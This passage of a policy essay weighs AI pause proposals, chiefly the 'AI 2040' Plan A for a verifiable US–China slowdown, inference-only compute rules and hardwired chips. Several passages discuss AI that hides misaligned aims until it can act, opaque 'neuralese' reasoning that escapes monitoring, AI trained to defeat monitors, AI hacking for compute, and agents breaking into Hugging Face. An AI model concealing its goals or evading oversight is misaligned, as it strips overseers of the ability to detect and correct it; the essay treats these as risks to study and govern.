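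These warnings are credible because they come from the government that promotes the industry. They suggest that if a pause sent a lot of money into robotics at once, much of it would go to factories and near-identical machines, because buying those is quicker than making robots reliable. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese AI robotics company, said in March that "the robots' IQ is too low" and that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working". The cause could be too little robot data or too weak a model for planning, and only the lack of data would be easy to fix during a pause.

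Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute takes a more favourable view of the waste, describing it as part of how China discovers which companies work. In other industries, the same approach ruined most competitors but left a few that could compete worldwide. But Reuters points out that electric cars and solar panels were already mature products when China subsidised their mass production, while humanoids still lack dexterity, reliability and customers. American investors might choose more carefully than local officials trying to create a champion, although private investors in China readily joined the rush.

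### Does wider use decide national advantage?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu have argued that the United States risks losing to China by focusing on ever more capable models while China puts useful ones into wide use. The economist Michael Spence made a related argument in 2025. He expects AI to follow a J-curve, in which companies spend heavily on equipment, software and training before productivity rises. He thinks the size of that rise will depend far more on how widely the economy adopts AI than on progress in frontier models.

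Spence worries that the United States leaves adoption to private companies. Technology, finance and professional services have the money and skills to experiment, but health care and construction lag behind, and companies in those sectors can't fix scattered data or awkward regulations by themselves. He thinks this would slow growth and eventually weaken national security. He recommends that the government guide adoption sector by sector, as it already guides innovation for defence. None of this requires a pause, and Spence notes that China also gives high priority to better models.

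It isn't clear that China is ahead in AI adoption, at least outside robotics. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone, while China's ministry reports that over 30% of large companies use AI. These figures cover very different groups of firms, so they can't show which country is ahead. But they don't suggest that American companies are ignoring AI while Chinese companies adopt it.

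The other reading is that China emphasises deployment because it can't get enough chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A laboratory without enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to make efficient models, give them away and look for uses. On this reading, China would scale up training as aggressively as the American companies if it could. The State Council's interest in AI chips and very large computing clusters fits this reading well.

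A shortage of chips can't fully explain China's policy. Its robotics strategy is older than the export restrictions, and its ageing, shrinking population gives factories a separate reason to automate. Serving AI agents to hundreds of millions of people also takes a lot of chips, so a shortage explains the preference for small models and robots better than the target of 90% adoption.

The best evidence would be how Chinese companies use additional chips. If they put most of them into larger training runs, the shortage was probably holding them back. If they keep their training runs roughly the same size and use the extra chips to serve customers, deployment is more likely to be a real preference. Company accounts would show this if they separated the computing costs of research from those of serving customers, as Anthropic's prospectus does. Chinese companies that already rent plenty of advanced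 chips outside China could provide an earlier test.

The risk of an American pause depends partly on why China emphasizes deployment. If a shortage of chips is the only reason, China would probably use the pause to catch up as fast as its chip supply allowed. It might feel less urgency if it prefers deployment, though it would still be training models.

Counts of devices or robots don't show whether the United States would lose by neglecting adoption. To find out, researchers would need to compare productivity in the same industry, such as hospitals or car-parts manufacturing, in both countries over several years. They could also check whether Chinese firms using models a few months behind the frontier gain as much as American firms using the newest ones. If they do, that would be good evidence that existing models can deliver most of the near-term benefit.

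## AI 2040: a US–China plan to slow AI and limit robot production

China would probably keep training AI through an American pause, so some people who want more time look for a way to slow both countries down together. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published a detailed plan for this called *AI 2040*, written as a story that ends in 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States makes good decisions throughout, while other countries follow their own interests.

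Under Plan A, people would use AI widely, and AI progress would stop for several years. But the halt would come in the 2030s, when AI would be far more capable than today's models, and governments would restrict robot production instead of promoting it.

### From the agreement to 2040

In the scenario, AI systems improve and their makers get richer in 2027 and 2028, but software companies still need human engineers. AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes the new president's options in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The president could let the companies race, slow them by the few months that America's lead allows, or slow them and also sabotage Chinese AI. A much more cautious president could ban new models altogether, which the group calls Plan S. In Plan A, the president offers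 China a deal that each side can check. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments would track AI chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres so large that a country could hardly hide them, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the others. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips.

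The governments then move the chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can monitor what the other's chips are doing. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models at these sites, up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. Other countries join in return for access, data centres and a share of the wealth.

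In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then, AI is about as good as the top human experts in every profession, a level the companies would have reached in 2030 without the deal. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. By about 2040, the governments trust them enough to give them some powers, such as a veto on launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. If researchers haven't solved alignment by then, the halt can continue.

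### What the extra time is for

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Each generation of systems could then design the next, and superintelligence might follow soon after. People would have to rely on AI to explain research they couldn't follow themselves. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under those conditions. He therefore considers a ban on this rapid chain of improvements the most important part of the plan.

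The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked why developers couldn't just fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI would presumably do after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that a very capable system might realise that its aims differed from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to, so tests might not reveal the problem in time. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design.

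Safer designs may also be less efficient. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, which people can read. A model could instead pass its thoughts along as raw numbers, which researchers call neuralese. Kokotajlo imagines a neuralese model that is five times as efficient but that nobody can monitor properly. A company in a race would be tempted to switch to it, but with more time, the company could keep the readable model despite its lower efficiency.

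The research would begin with control, meaning safeguards that work even if an AI system is untrustworthy. Systems from different companies would monitor one another. Other teams would train AI to get past the monitors, then strengthen whatever had failed. With these safeguards in place, researchers could vary the training and see how behaviour changed, until they had expert-level systems with a strong aversion to lying. Nobody could be sure that these systems would stay honest in every new situation, but a vast workforce of mostly honest AI experts could look for stronger methods, ideally designs whose behaviour people can prove things about.

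All of this depends on people judging the first expert-level systems correctly. Kokotajlo says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, expect officials to approve designs that only seem aligned. His own greatest worry about Plan A is similarly that regulators will approve something dangerous.

Under the plan, companies would publish the logs of their training data centres, including the designs and training methods they used. Independent scientists could then study the work, and rivals would have a good reason to point out each other's mistakes. The public could also check whether a company had trained its models to favour a politician. Companies would keep customers' conversations private, along with the models' parameters, because anyone with the parameters could remove the safeguards. But nobody could take back a dangerous method after a company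 had published it.

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt its plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these rough personal guesses imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. If the race continues instead, Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

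A three-year pause at today's level would provide some of this time but not the workforce. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment without AI help. If he is right, a short pause could be enough only if existing models turned out to be very good at alignment research.

### Abundance during a slowdown

Kokotajlo argues that a slowdown is compatible with abundance, but only a small part of his argument concerns models like today's. He guesses that if all AI progress stopped now, the next 20 years would still bring about as much change as the internet did. Companies have barely begun to explore what existing models can do or to build software and businesses around them. The same reasoning applies to Plan S as the group describes it, which keeps existing models in use and allows new data centres to serve them.

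This supports the claim that existing models still have much unused potential. But he gives no growth rate, and he is talking about 20 years, not three. Anthropic's lower estimate for current models is 0.9 percentage points a year. If that somehow lasted 20 years, it would add about 20% to output per worker, a large but slow gain.

The story's extreme figures depend on much stronger AI. The economy grows by around 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. An economy growing at the average rate in Sytsma's Agent World, where AI also replaces workers, would expand only 1.8-fold in a decade.

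Kokotajlo gets such high numbers by treating AI as a new population. He assumes that each system can do what a top expert does, faster and for less money, and that the number of systems grows as quickly as factories can make chips and robots, doubling once or twice a year. If AI starts out doing 1% as much work as people do and its numbers double every year, the total amount of work rises by 1% in the first year, 39% in the seventh and 84% in the tenth, because by then nearly all the workers are AI.

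To double output, an economy has to double its buildings and equipment as well as its labour. The projection therefore holds only if robots can build factories, power stations and more robots almost as fast as the AI population grows. A shortage of electricity or some mineral, or robots as slow and clumsy as today's humanoids, could hold up the whole cycle.

People without jobs would live on a citizens' dividend. Astral Codex Ten reports that it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. The plan ties the dividend to the supply of compute, so the payment can grow faster than the economy for a while, but the dollar amounts are unreliable. People outside the United States would get less. According to a comment under the forum post *Job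 less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the plan includes this difference only because it seemed more plausible.

None of these figures can support a pause on today's models. They describe the benefits of training much better ones, with several years' delay.

### Why the plan limits robots

The growth depends on robots, but governments in the story limit both compute and robots so that the economy doubles at most about once a year. Companies trade permits under the limit, and the scheme raises the money for the dividend. Governments also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, where every party to the agreement can watch what happens.

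One reason for the limits is that governments in the story fear faster growth would destabilise their countries. Kokotajlo expects life in this period to be bewildering even with them.

Another reason to limit growth is the balance of power. Alexander gives the example of America's economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and America could easily crush China. China would foresee this and might act before it was too late. A shared limit on growth removes some of the reason for an arms race, much as the shared ceiling on AI models does.

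Zones also make dangerous research easier to spot. Someone could use the technology that cures cancer to make biological weapons, and inspectors can watch a few sites more closely than a whole country. The zones keep enormous automated factories away from people's homes, too.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who broadly sympathises with the plan, adds a military reason in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The agreement relies on each country being able to destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapses. Destroying them achieves little if the other country can quickly make more, and billions of robots could build chip factories to supply new data centres. So the robots and factories also have to be located where the rival can destroy them.

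Given Davidson's point, robots may not be a safe use for the money, because a large enough robot workforce could build the machines that train language models. Simply moving money from training to robots would increase robot production, which Plan A restricts.

The limits are meant for robots that can run a factory with little human help, and today's humanoids are far from able to do that. Spending another $10 billion on them wouldn't upset the balance between the US and China. But if the money made robots capable and common, as its supporters hope, governments would need limits. These would be easier to agree on early, before companies and voters depended on unrestricted production.

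### Would the two governments agree?

Kokotajlo thinks a deal would serve nearly everyone's interests. Americans who aren't worried about losing control of AI might still worry that whoever commands a superintelligence could become a dictator, or that rivals would go to war to prevent it. China might want a deal if its leaders came to fear AI or realised they wouldn't catch up. The United States would give up its secret methods, which he calls a serious concession, and in return would lock in some of its lead in compute.

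He was less hopeful about what leaders believed as of July. He thought China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and felt that time was on their side. If they kept believing both, they wouldn't want a deal. He guessed that the United States was even less likely to end up wanting one, because the country in the lead can easily persuade itself that things are fine.

Other readers doubt that the plan is politically feasible. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a president who feared the AI companies might just take them over. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of the plan was too strange to persuade policymakers.

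Kokotajlo replies that opinions can change quickly in a crisis. His group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and AI companies. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, though usually after a superintelligent system had already gone rogue. These games are weak evidence, since the players know they lose nothing real by agreeing to a shutdown. Kokotajlo also points to the Trump administration, which went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a deployment of Claude.

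Richard Ngo, who has written a critique of the plan, objected that many Americans already want strict rules for AI, whatever China does. This changed Kokotajlo's mind somewhat. He now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies, for instance by limiting how much compute they use for research, and then inviting China to do the same. He believes this would slow China too, because its developers copy American ideas, train on the outputs of American models and probably benefit from spying.

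If so, an American pause would be less risky than it looks. But Chinese laboratories could still use the early months to close the remaining gap, and their own researchers might find other ways forward once they had nobody left to copy.

The two governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, two months after Plan A appeared. Kokotajlo expects a deal to look less like a single treaty than like US–Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials stayed in constant contact while their countries spied on each other. Regular talks would fit that model, but the governments could talk for years without their companies slowing training. Plan A also requires them to list their chips, admit each other's inspectors and publish research. An exchange of chip inventories, or a joint trial of monitoring equipment at one data centre, would be much better evidence than the dialogue that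 the plan is feasible.

Kokotajlo warns that even an inventory of chips could be difficult, because smuggling means the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in the country are. It might then be unable to prove that it was complying with a deal, even if it wanted one. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

### If the agreement collapsed

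Companies keep building data centres throughout Plan A, which creates the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter feared. The group proposes that if the deal breaks down, each country destroys the chips the other has added since the deal began. New chips could also need codes sent regularly by the rival country to keep working. The United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them without attacking its rival's home territory. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be very expensive but to kill almost no one.

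Davidson has calculated how much depends on the threat. AI 2040 estimates that ten times as much compute would make a rapid chain of AI improving AI about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to a chain that would have taken a year in 2030.

| If the deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | the same | none | one year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
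| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

If one side cheated, the other would have to notice and act within days, perhaps hours. Meanwhile, the cheating side could copy its new models to a safe place, disable the shutdown codes and send troops to defend its data centres.

Davidson mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's chips. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter them from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American chips, the United States would destroy China's in return, and the exchange would also destroy much of both countries' industry. China would also be left with a smaller share of the world's compute. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% and China 20%, but if only the stocks from before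 the deal survived, the United States would have 80% and China 8%.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying chips would be enormous and says it should be, so that governments would do it only to stop something that frightened them even more and would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He admits that if an American company announced it could now build superintelligence safely, other countries might be uneasy but not sure enough to wreck their own economies, and might do nothing and hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem. That comparison is fair, but he concedes that the threat might fail in the kind of doubtful case that regulators are likely to face.

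Davidson would start with the opposite approach, banning new chip factories and data centres while AI improves slowly through better software. He argues that a collapse would then be much less dangerous, and that governments could allow more hardware later, whereas nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres that already existed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but says that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that a new type of AI is more likely to break existing safety methods than extra copies of a familiar one are. Safe designs might also need ten times as much compute. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

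Their disagreement matters for any pause that moves money into deployment, because such a pause would let the stock of chips grow, as Plan A does, but without Plan A's means of destroying them.

### Hidden projects

The group assumes that inspectors find 98.5% of the chips and China hides the other 1.5%. In one branch of the story, China builds a secret laboratory beneath a hydroelectric power station. The group calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

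The open projects were only about a year away from superintelligence, so that sounds long, but it roughly follows from the rule about compute. If ten times as much compute gives five times the speed, a project with 1.5% of the compute would take about 19 times as long.

Kokotajlo also replies more generally that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies, with far more chips, could get there in a few months. He thinks this makes the present race even more alarming and strengthens the case for a deal.

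The reply works only if progress depends mainly on compute. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of algorithm matters more, a secret laboratory with the right idea might be quick enough. Plan A could even help it, since companies would publish their research. The group hopes that companies will put less effort into finding new algorithms when they can't keep them secret, but a single researcher could still find a dangerous one.

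### Surveillance

Kokotajlo says governments could ignore laptops when tracking the world's chips, because about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. But Astral Codex Ten points out that ordinary university equipment may one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and that preventing this completely could take measures that seem authoritarian. This is one reason the group wants to finish within a decade or two. A reader on Astral Codex Ten noted that the plan considers limits on consumer hardware only if demand for it grows rapidly.

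Some of the tools in the story raise a harder problem because a government could misuse them. Kokotajlo would like governments to use AI auditors that search a person's data for the answer to one question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete themselves. Rodriguez asked what would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator from getting around the restriction. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a lot of data and that the auditors would limit what they could do with it. But the auditors would limit a government only while courts, or somebody else, could force it to use them.

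In the story, AI makes lie detectors reliable in the mid-2030s, and voters use them to test politicians. He also admits that politicians might instead use them to find whistleblowers.

A three-year pause on today's models would need much less of this. Officials would have to know what large data centres were doing, but they wouldn't have to manage a society full of expert-level AI.

### Does it slow AI enough?

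Many people will object that a slowdown in which nearly everyone loses their job within a decade isn't very slow. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects the speed of change to be one of the few points people discuss, since most won't read the plan. In the comments, readers argued over whether any government could keep control of "a million digital von Neumanns", after the mathematician John von Neumann. One thought the monitoring would stop such systems from building a more powerful successor unless they first explained the method to humans, who could then build something safer. The commenter accepted that an AI system might try to get the compute by hacking instead.

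Kokotajlo has some sympathy with this objection. He says that a complete shutdown would spare people the upheaval, and that anyone who can find a more cautious plan that works should follow it. He prefers Plan A because a later president could cancel a shutdown, and the race would then resume with alignment no closer to being solved.

Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. While an agreement holds, any hidden project gets closer to success, and chips improve until small groups can train dangerous models. The group settled on a delay of about ten years. Kokotajlo would extend it if alignment research went badly and the agreement looked stable, and shorten it if the agreement were about to fail.

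A three-year pause that kept AI at the level of today's models would be more cautious than Plan A while it lasted, since nobody would build expert-level AI. The greater danger would come when it ended, because if the pause simply expired, companies in both countries could start racing again the next day. Under Plan A, the two governments raise the limit on AI together and keep inspecting each other's data centres.

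## Rules and chips that allow models to be used but not trained

A government that wanted people to keep using today's models while nobody trained better ones would need a rule it could check that companies were following. It could limit how companies use their chips, or have manufacturers make chips that run models but are impractical for training them. Both methods would move computing power into deployment, but they wouldn't pay for robots, and some versions would make robots harder to train.

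### A minimum share for customers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tentatively proposes measures that the United States could adopt without waiting for a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. The simplest is an external inference minimum of 100%. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle, which amounts to a pause. The group thinks the government could impose this almost immediately, but sees it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

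A later rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. Suppose a company now spends 60% of its compute on research and training, a figure between OpenAI's half and Anthropic's two thirds.

| Use of compute | Now (assumed) | 100% minimum | 70% and 25% minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Published safety research | none required | 0% | 25% |
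| Other research and training | 60% | 0% | 5% |

The share of compute used for ordinary research and training would fall twelvefold, from 60% to 5%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also improve models' capabilities, as much as using another 5% of compute for ordinary research and training would, so the effective cut would be sixfold. Customers would get 1.75 times their previous capacity, or 2.5 times under the 100% rule.

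Progress would slow by a smaller factor, because a company would drop its least promising experiments first and its total compute would keep growing. If the total tripled every year, 5% of it would match today's research compute after about two years and three months. The government would have to keep tightening the rule, and the group wants it to do so by measuring what models can do, including unreleased models.

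A limit on research compute still delays dangerous capabilities much more than postponing a single training run does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's estimate that if a company delayed one pre-training run by six weeks and carried on with its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

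What counts toward the 25% for safety is hard to define, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. So auditors would mainly check that the company publishes the work. A company that used its safety share to build better models would be paying for research its competitors could use. Companies could ask to withhold some details, such as a model's architecture. The group would start with a 5% share, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety results. Chinese laboratories could also read the published work, which may be one reason the group doesn't want the United States to publish all its AI research unilaterally.

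In August the group thought the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow each company about 1% a month. If three companies ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would still be about 40%. Such estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on compute treats every company alike. By December, Lifland and his colleagues thought limits on research compute were the better choice for now.

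### Ways around the rule

A company that expected a 100% minimum could generate training data beforehand and store it. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to make inference cheaper while the rule was in force.

Serving customers can be a way to prepare for training. A laboratory could sell inference to a friendly firm, which would have the model attempt millions of programming tasks, keep the successful attempts and sell them back. The laboratory would then have data for its next round of training, even though it had only served a customer. It could also use records of ordinary customers' requests as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything they keep from serving customers.

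The group thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce this, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with the access of a privileged employee. The auditors would check that the compute a company reports as external inference serves outsiders, and that none of the forbidden data ends up in training.

Customers' own research would be harder to police. A start-up could buy the extra inference and use it to search for better training methods. It might not have the chips for a large training run, but it could sell the methods to a company that had them, or save the methods until the rule ended.

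More inference can also make an old model perform like a newer one. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with relatively little compute can reach frontier performance if its users pay for repeated attempts, longer reasoning or software that guides it through many steps. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts will solve it about 88% of the time. This helps people get more out of existing models, but it weakens a safety rule that limits only training.

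### Chips that run only approved models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in Mint.

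To train a model, chips run an example through it, compare the result with the desired one, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. A large training run therefore needs tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. Inference does not change the parameters and can use much smaller groups of chips.

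A chip designer can exploit these differences. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs and specialise in the ones that inference needs. Weak connections between chips would also hinder training. But chips with built-in networking limits don't exist yet, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Weak connections alone probably wouldn't stop a determined developer for ten years.

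The chips could also be designed to run only approved models. A chip could, for instance, check a model's digital signature before loading it. The strictest method is to build the model's parameters into the silicon, so that the chip can never run a different model. A company called Taalas already does this. Its chips produce about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). A chip with built-in parameters doesn't have to fetch them from memory, but it still has to move the working data for each conversation. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that building in the parameters therefore removes only part of the cost of inference.

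Few companies now want chips built around a single model, because a better model soon replaces it. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue in Mint that a pause would make these chips more attractive. If the best model stayed the same for several years, a chip built around it could pay for itself, and deployment would get cheaper without any new training.

These chips would have drawbacks for users. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, the owner of a chip with that model built in would have to replace the chip. Developers also couldn't use inference-only chips for distillation, which is a form of training. The companies behind the approved models would have little competition, so under the proposal regulators would stop them from exploiting their position.

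An ordinary inference chip wouldn't be enough for this plan. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, isn't designed to run only OpenAI's models. Governments would have to require the restrictions, since chip buyers have no reason to ask for them.

### The suppliers governments could control

Making advanced chips in secret would be very hard. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could halt production if they had to,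 and that nobody could build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips today.

Controls on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would affect the fewest products outside AI, while a limit on advanced processors would also affect phones and laptops. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026).

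The hardwired pause can't simply close these factories, though, because inference-only chips would be made on similar production lines. Inspectors would have to check each design and count the chips each factory made. They would also need engineers to look for ways to train models on supposedly inference-only chips.

China has come closest to making chips without foreign suppliers. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still has to buy other components abroad. He thinks the supplying countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to join, but that this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. A new way of making AI chips without enormous factories would also weaken the plan. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this as one way governments could lose control of AI, but describes it as speculative.

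### Finding and retiring the old chips

*The Closing Window* says chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new ones. Fithian expects tax records to help, since a business that hides $10 million of computer equipment also gives up a large tax deduction. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says he and his co-authors think governments could find more than 99.9% of existing chips. *AI 2040* estimates 98.5%.

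That small difference could determine whether the plan works. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million chips that can train frontier models. If inspectors find 98.5% of them, 150,000 stay hidden, compared with 10,000 if they find 99.9%. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. Someone who gathered all 150,000 hidden chips in one place could match that training run, but with 10,000 chips it would take about three to five years.

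New chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the old ones. Until then, governments would have to make sure that the registered chips only did inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes one possible check, in which inspectors take a sample of the requests that a data centre claims to have answered, run them through the approved model and see whether the answers match. If a company invented 1% of a million answers and inspectors tested one in every thousand, the chance of missing all the false ones would be less than one in 10,000. Inspectors would also have to measure total computation, because a company could answer every request honestly and still train a model on the same chips.

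Fithian says the tools for allowing models to be used but not trained still need some time. Lui wants governments to work on checking training too, rather than rely only on inference checks. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let companies do some training within agreed limits.

Human inspectors could do some of the checking before the technology is ready. A proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors from the United States and China inside the AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. The 1987 arrangement that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), is a partial precedent. But an AI inspector might learn a great deal from reading a rival's code, whereas a missile inspector learns little that would help to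 build a better missile.

After the changeover, governments would retire the old chips, which would remove the hardware overhang and make cheating harder. In a pause like the one in *AI 2040*, compute keeps growing even when everybody complies, so a country that starts a secret project later can reach the frontier sooner, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows. If the new chips can't train models, that growth helps a country that cheats much less.

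### How long it could last

The authors think a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. For it to last that long, efficiency would have to improve slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two chips ten years from now. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, it would still need fewer than 2,000.

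These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Researchers have to test many new ideas in large training runs, so a pause would slow efficiency gains. And a cheat who only matched Astra would have a model that everyone else could already use. The authors expect that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond it. But efficiency gains would reduce that number too, and inference-only chips don't prevent people from thinking of better algorithms.

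### A treaty that also restricts research

Scher and colleagues would close this gap by restricting research as well as training. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start far below the frontier. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four and five times as many operations as the limit, respectively.

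The treaty has the same basic aim as the hardwired pause, since people could keep using existing models. But it keeps today's chips in service and relies on inspectors to monitor how they are used. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would take about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

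The research limits would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. A single discovery can match years of ordinary progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the computation needed about sevenfold, as much as two years of normal gains. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the training limits effective. Without these limits on research, officials might eventually have to monitor home computers.

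The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and other dangers, such as misuse, were under control. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspectors' powers could help an authoritarian government, although they think racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of dictatorship.

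Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place, a country that quits could also start training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more without the chips and the industry that makes them. The hardwired pause would provide some of that delay, but its factories would stay open and could go back to making training chips.

A low ceiling also gives inspectors more time. According to *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, better models speed up the development of their successors, so the last steps to dangerous AI will probably be the quickest. If governments stop at a higher level, a country that breaks the rules starts closer to dangerous AI and has better AI to help it get there. This is an argument for pausing now instead of waiting for the expert-level systems in *AI 2040*.

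### What happens to robot training

Robot developers need far less computation than frontier laboratories, but they still need chips that can train models. Under the draft treaty, the robot models π0 and Helix would fall between the two thresholds, so companies could train similar models only with approval and by approved methods. Some newer designs would exceed the upper threshold. The video-generating world model that used about 60 times the compute of Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 40% over the threshold. If the training compute of models like π0.5 grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend, they would reach the threshold in early 2027.

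Scher and colleagues promise exceptions for safe AI with a specific use, such as self-driving cars. Robots look less like this kind of narrow AI as they become more useful. A robot that only loads parts in a factory would probably qualify, but it's harder to say whether regulators would exempt a general household robot, which has to understand instructions, plan and learn many different tasks.

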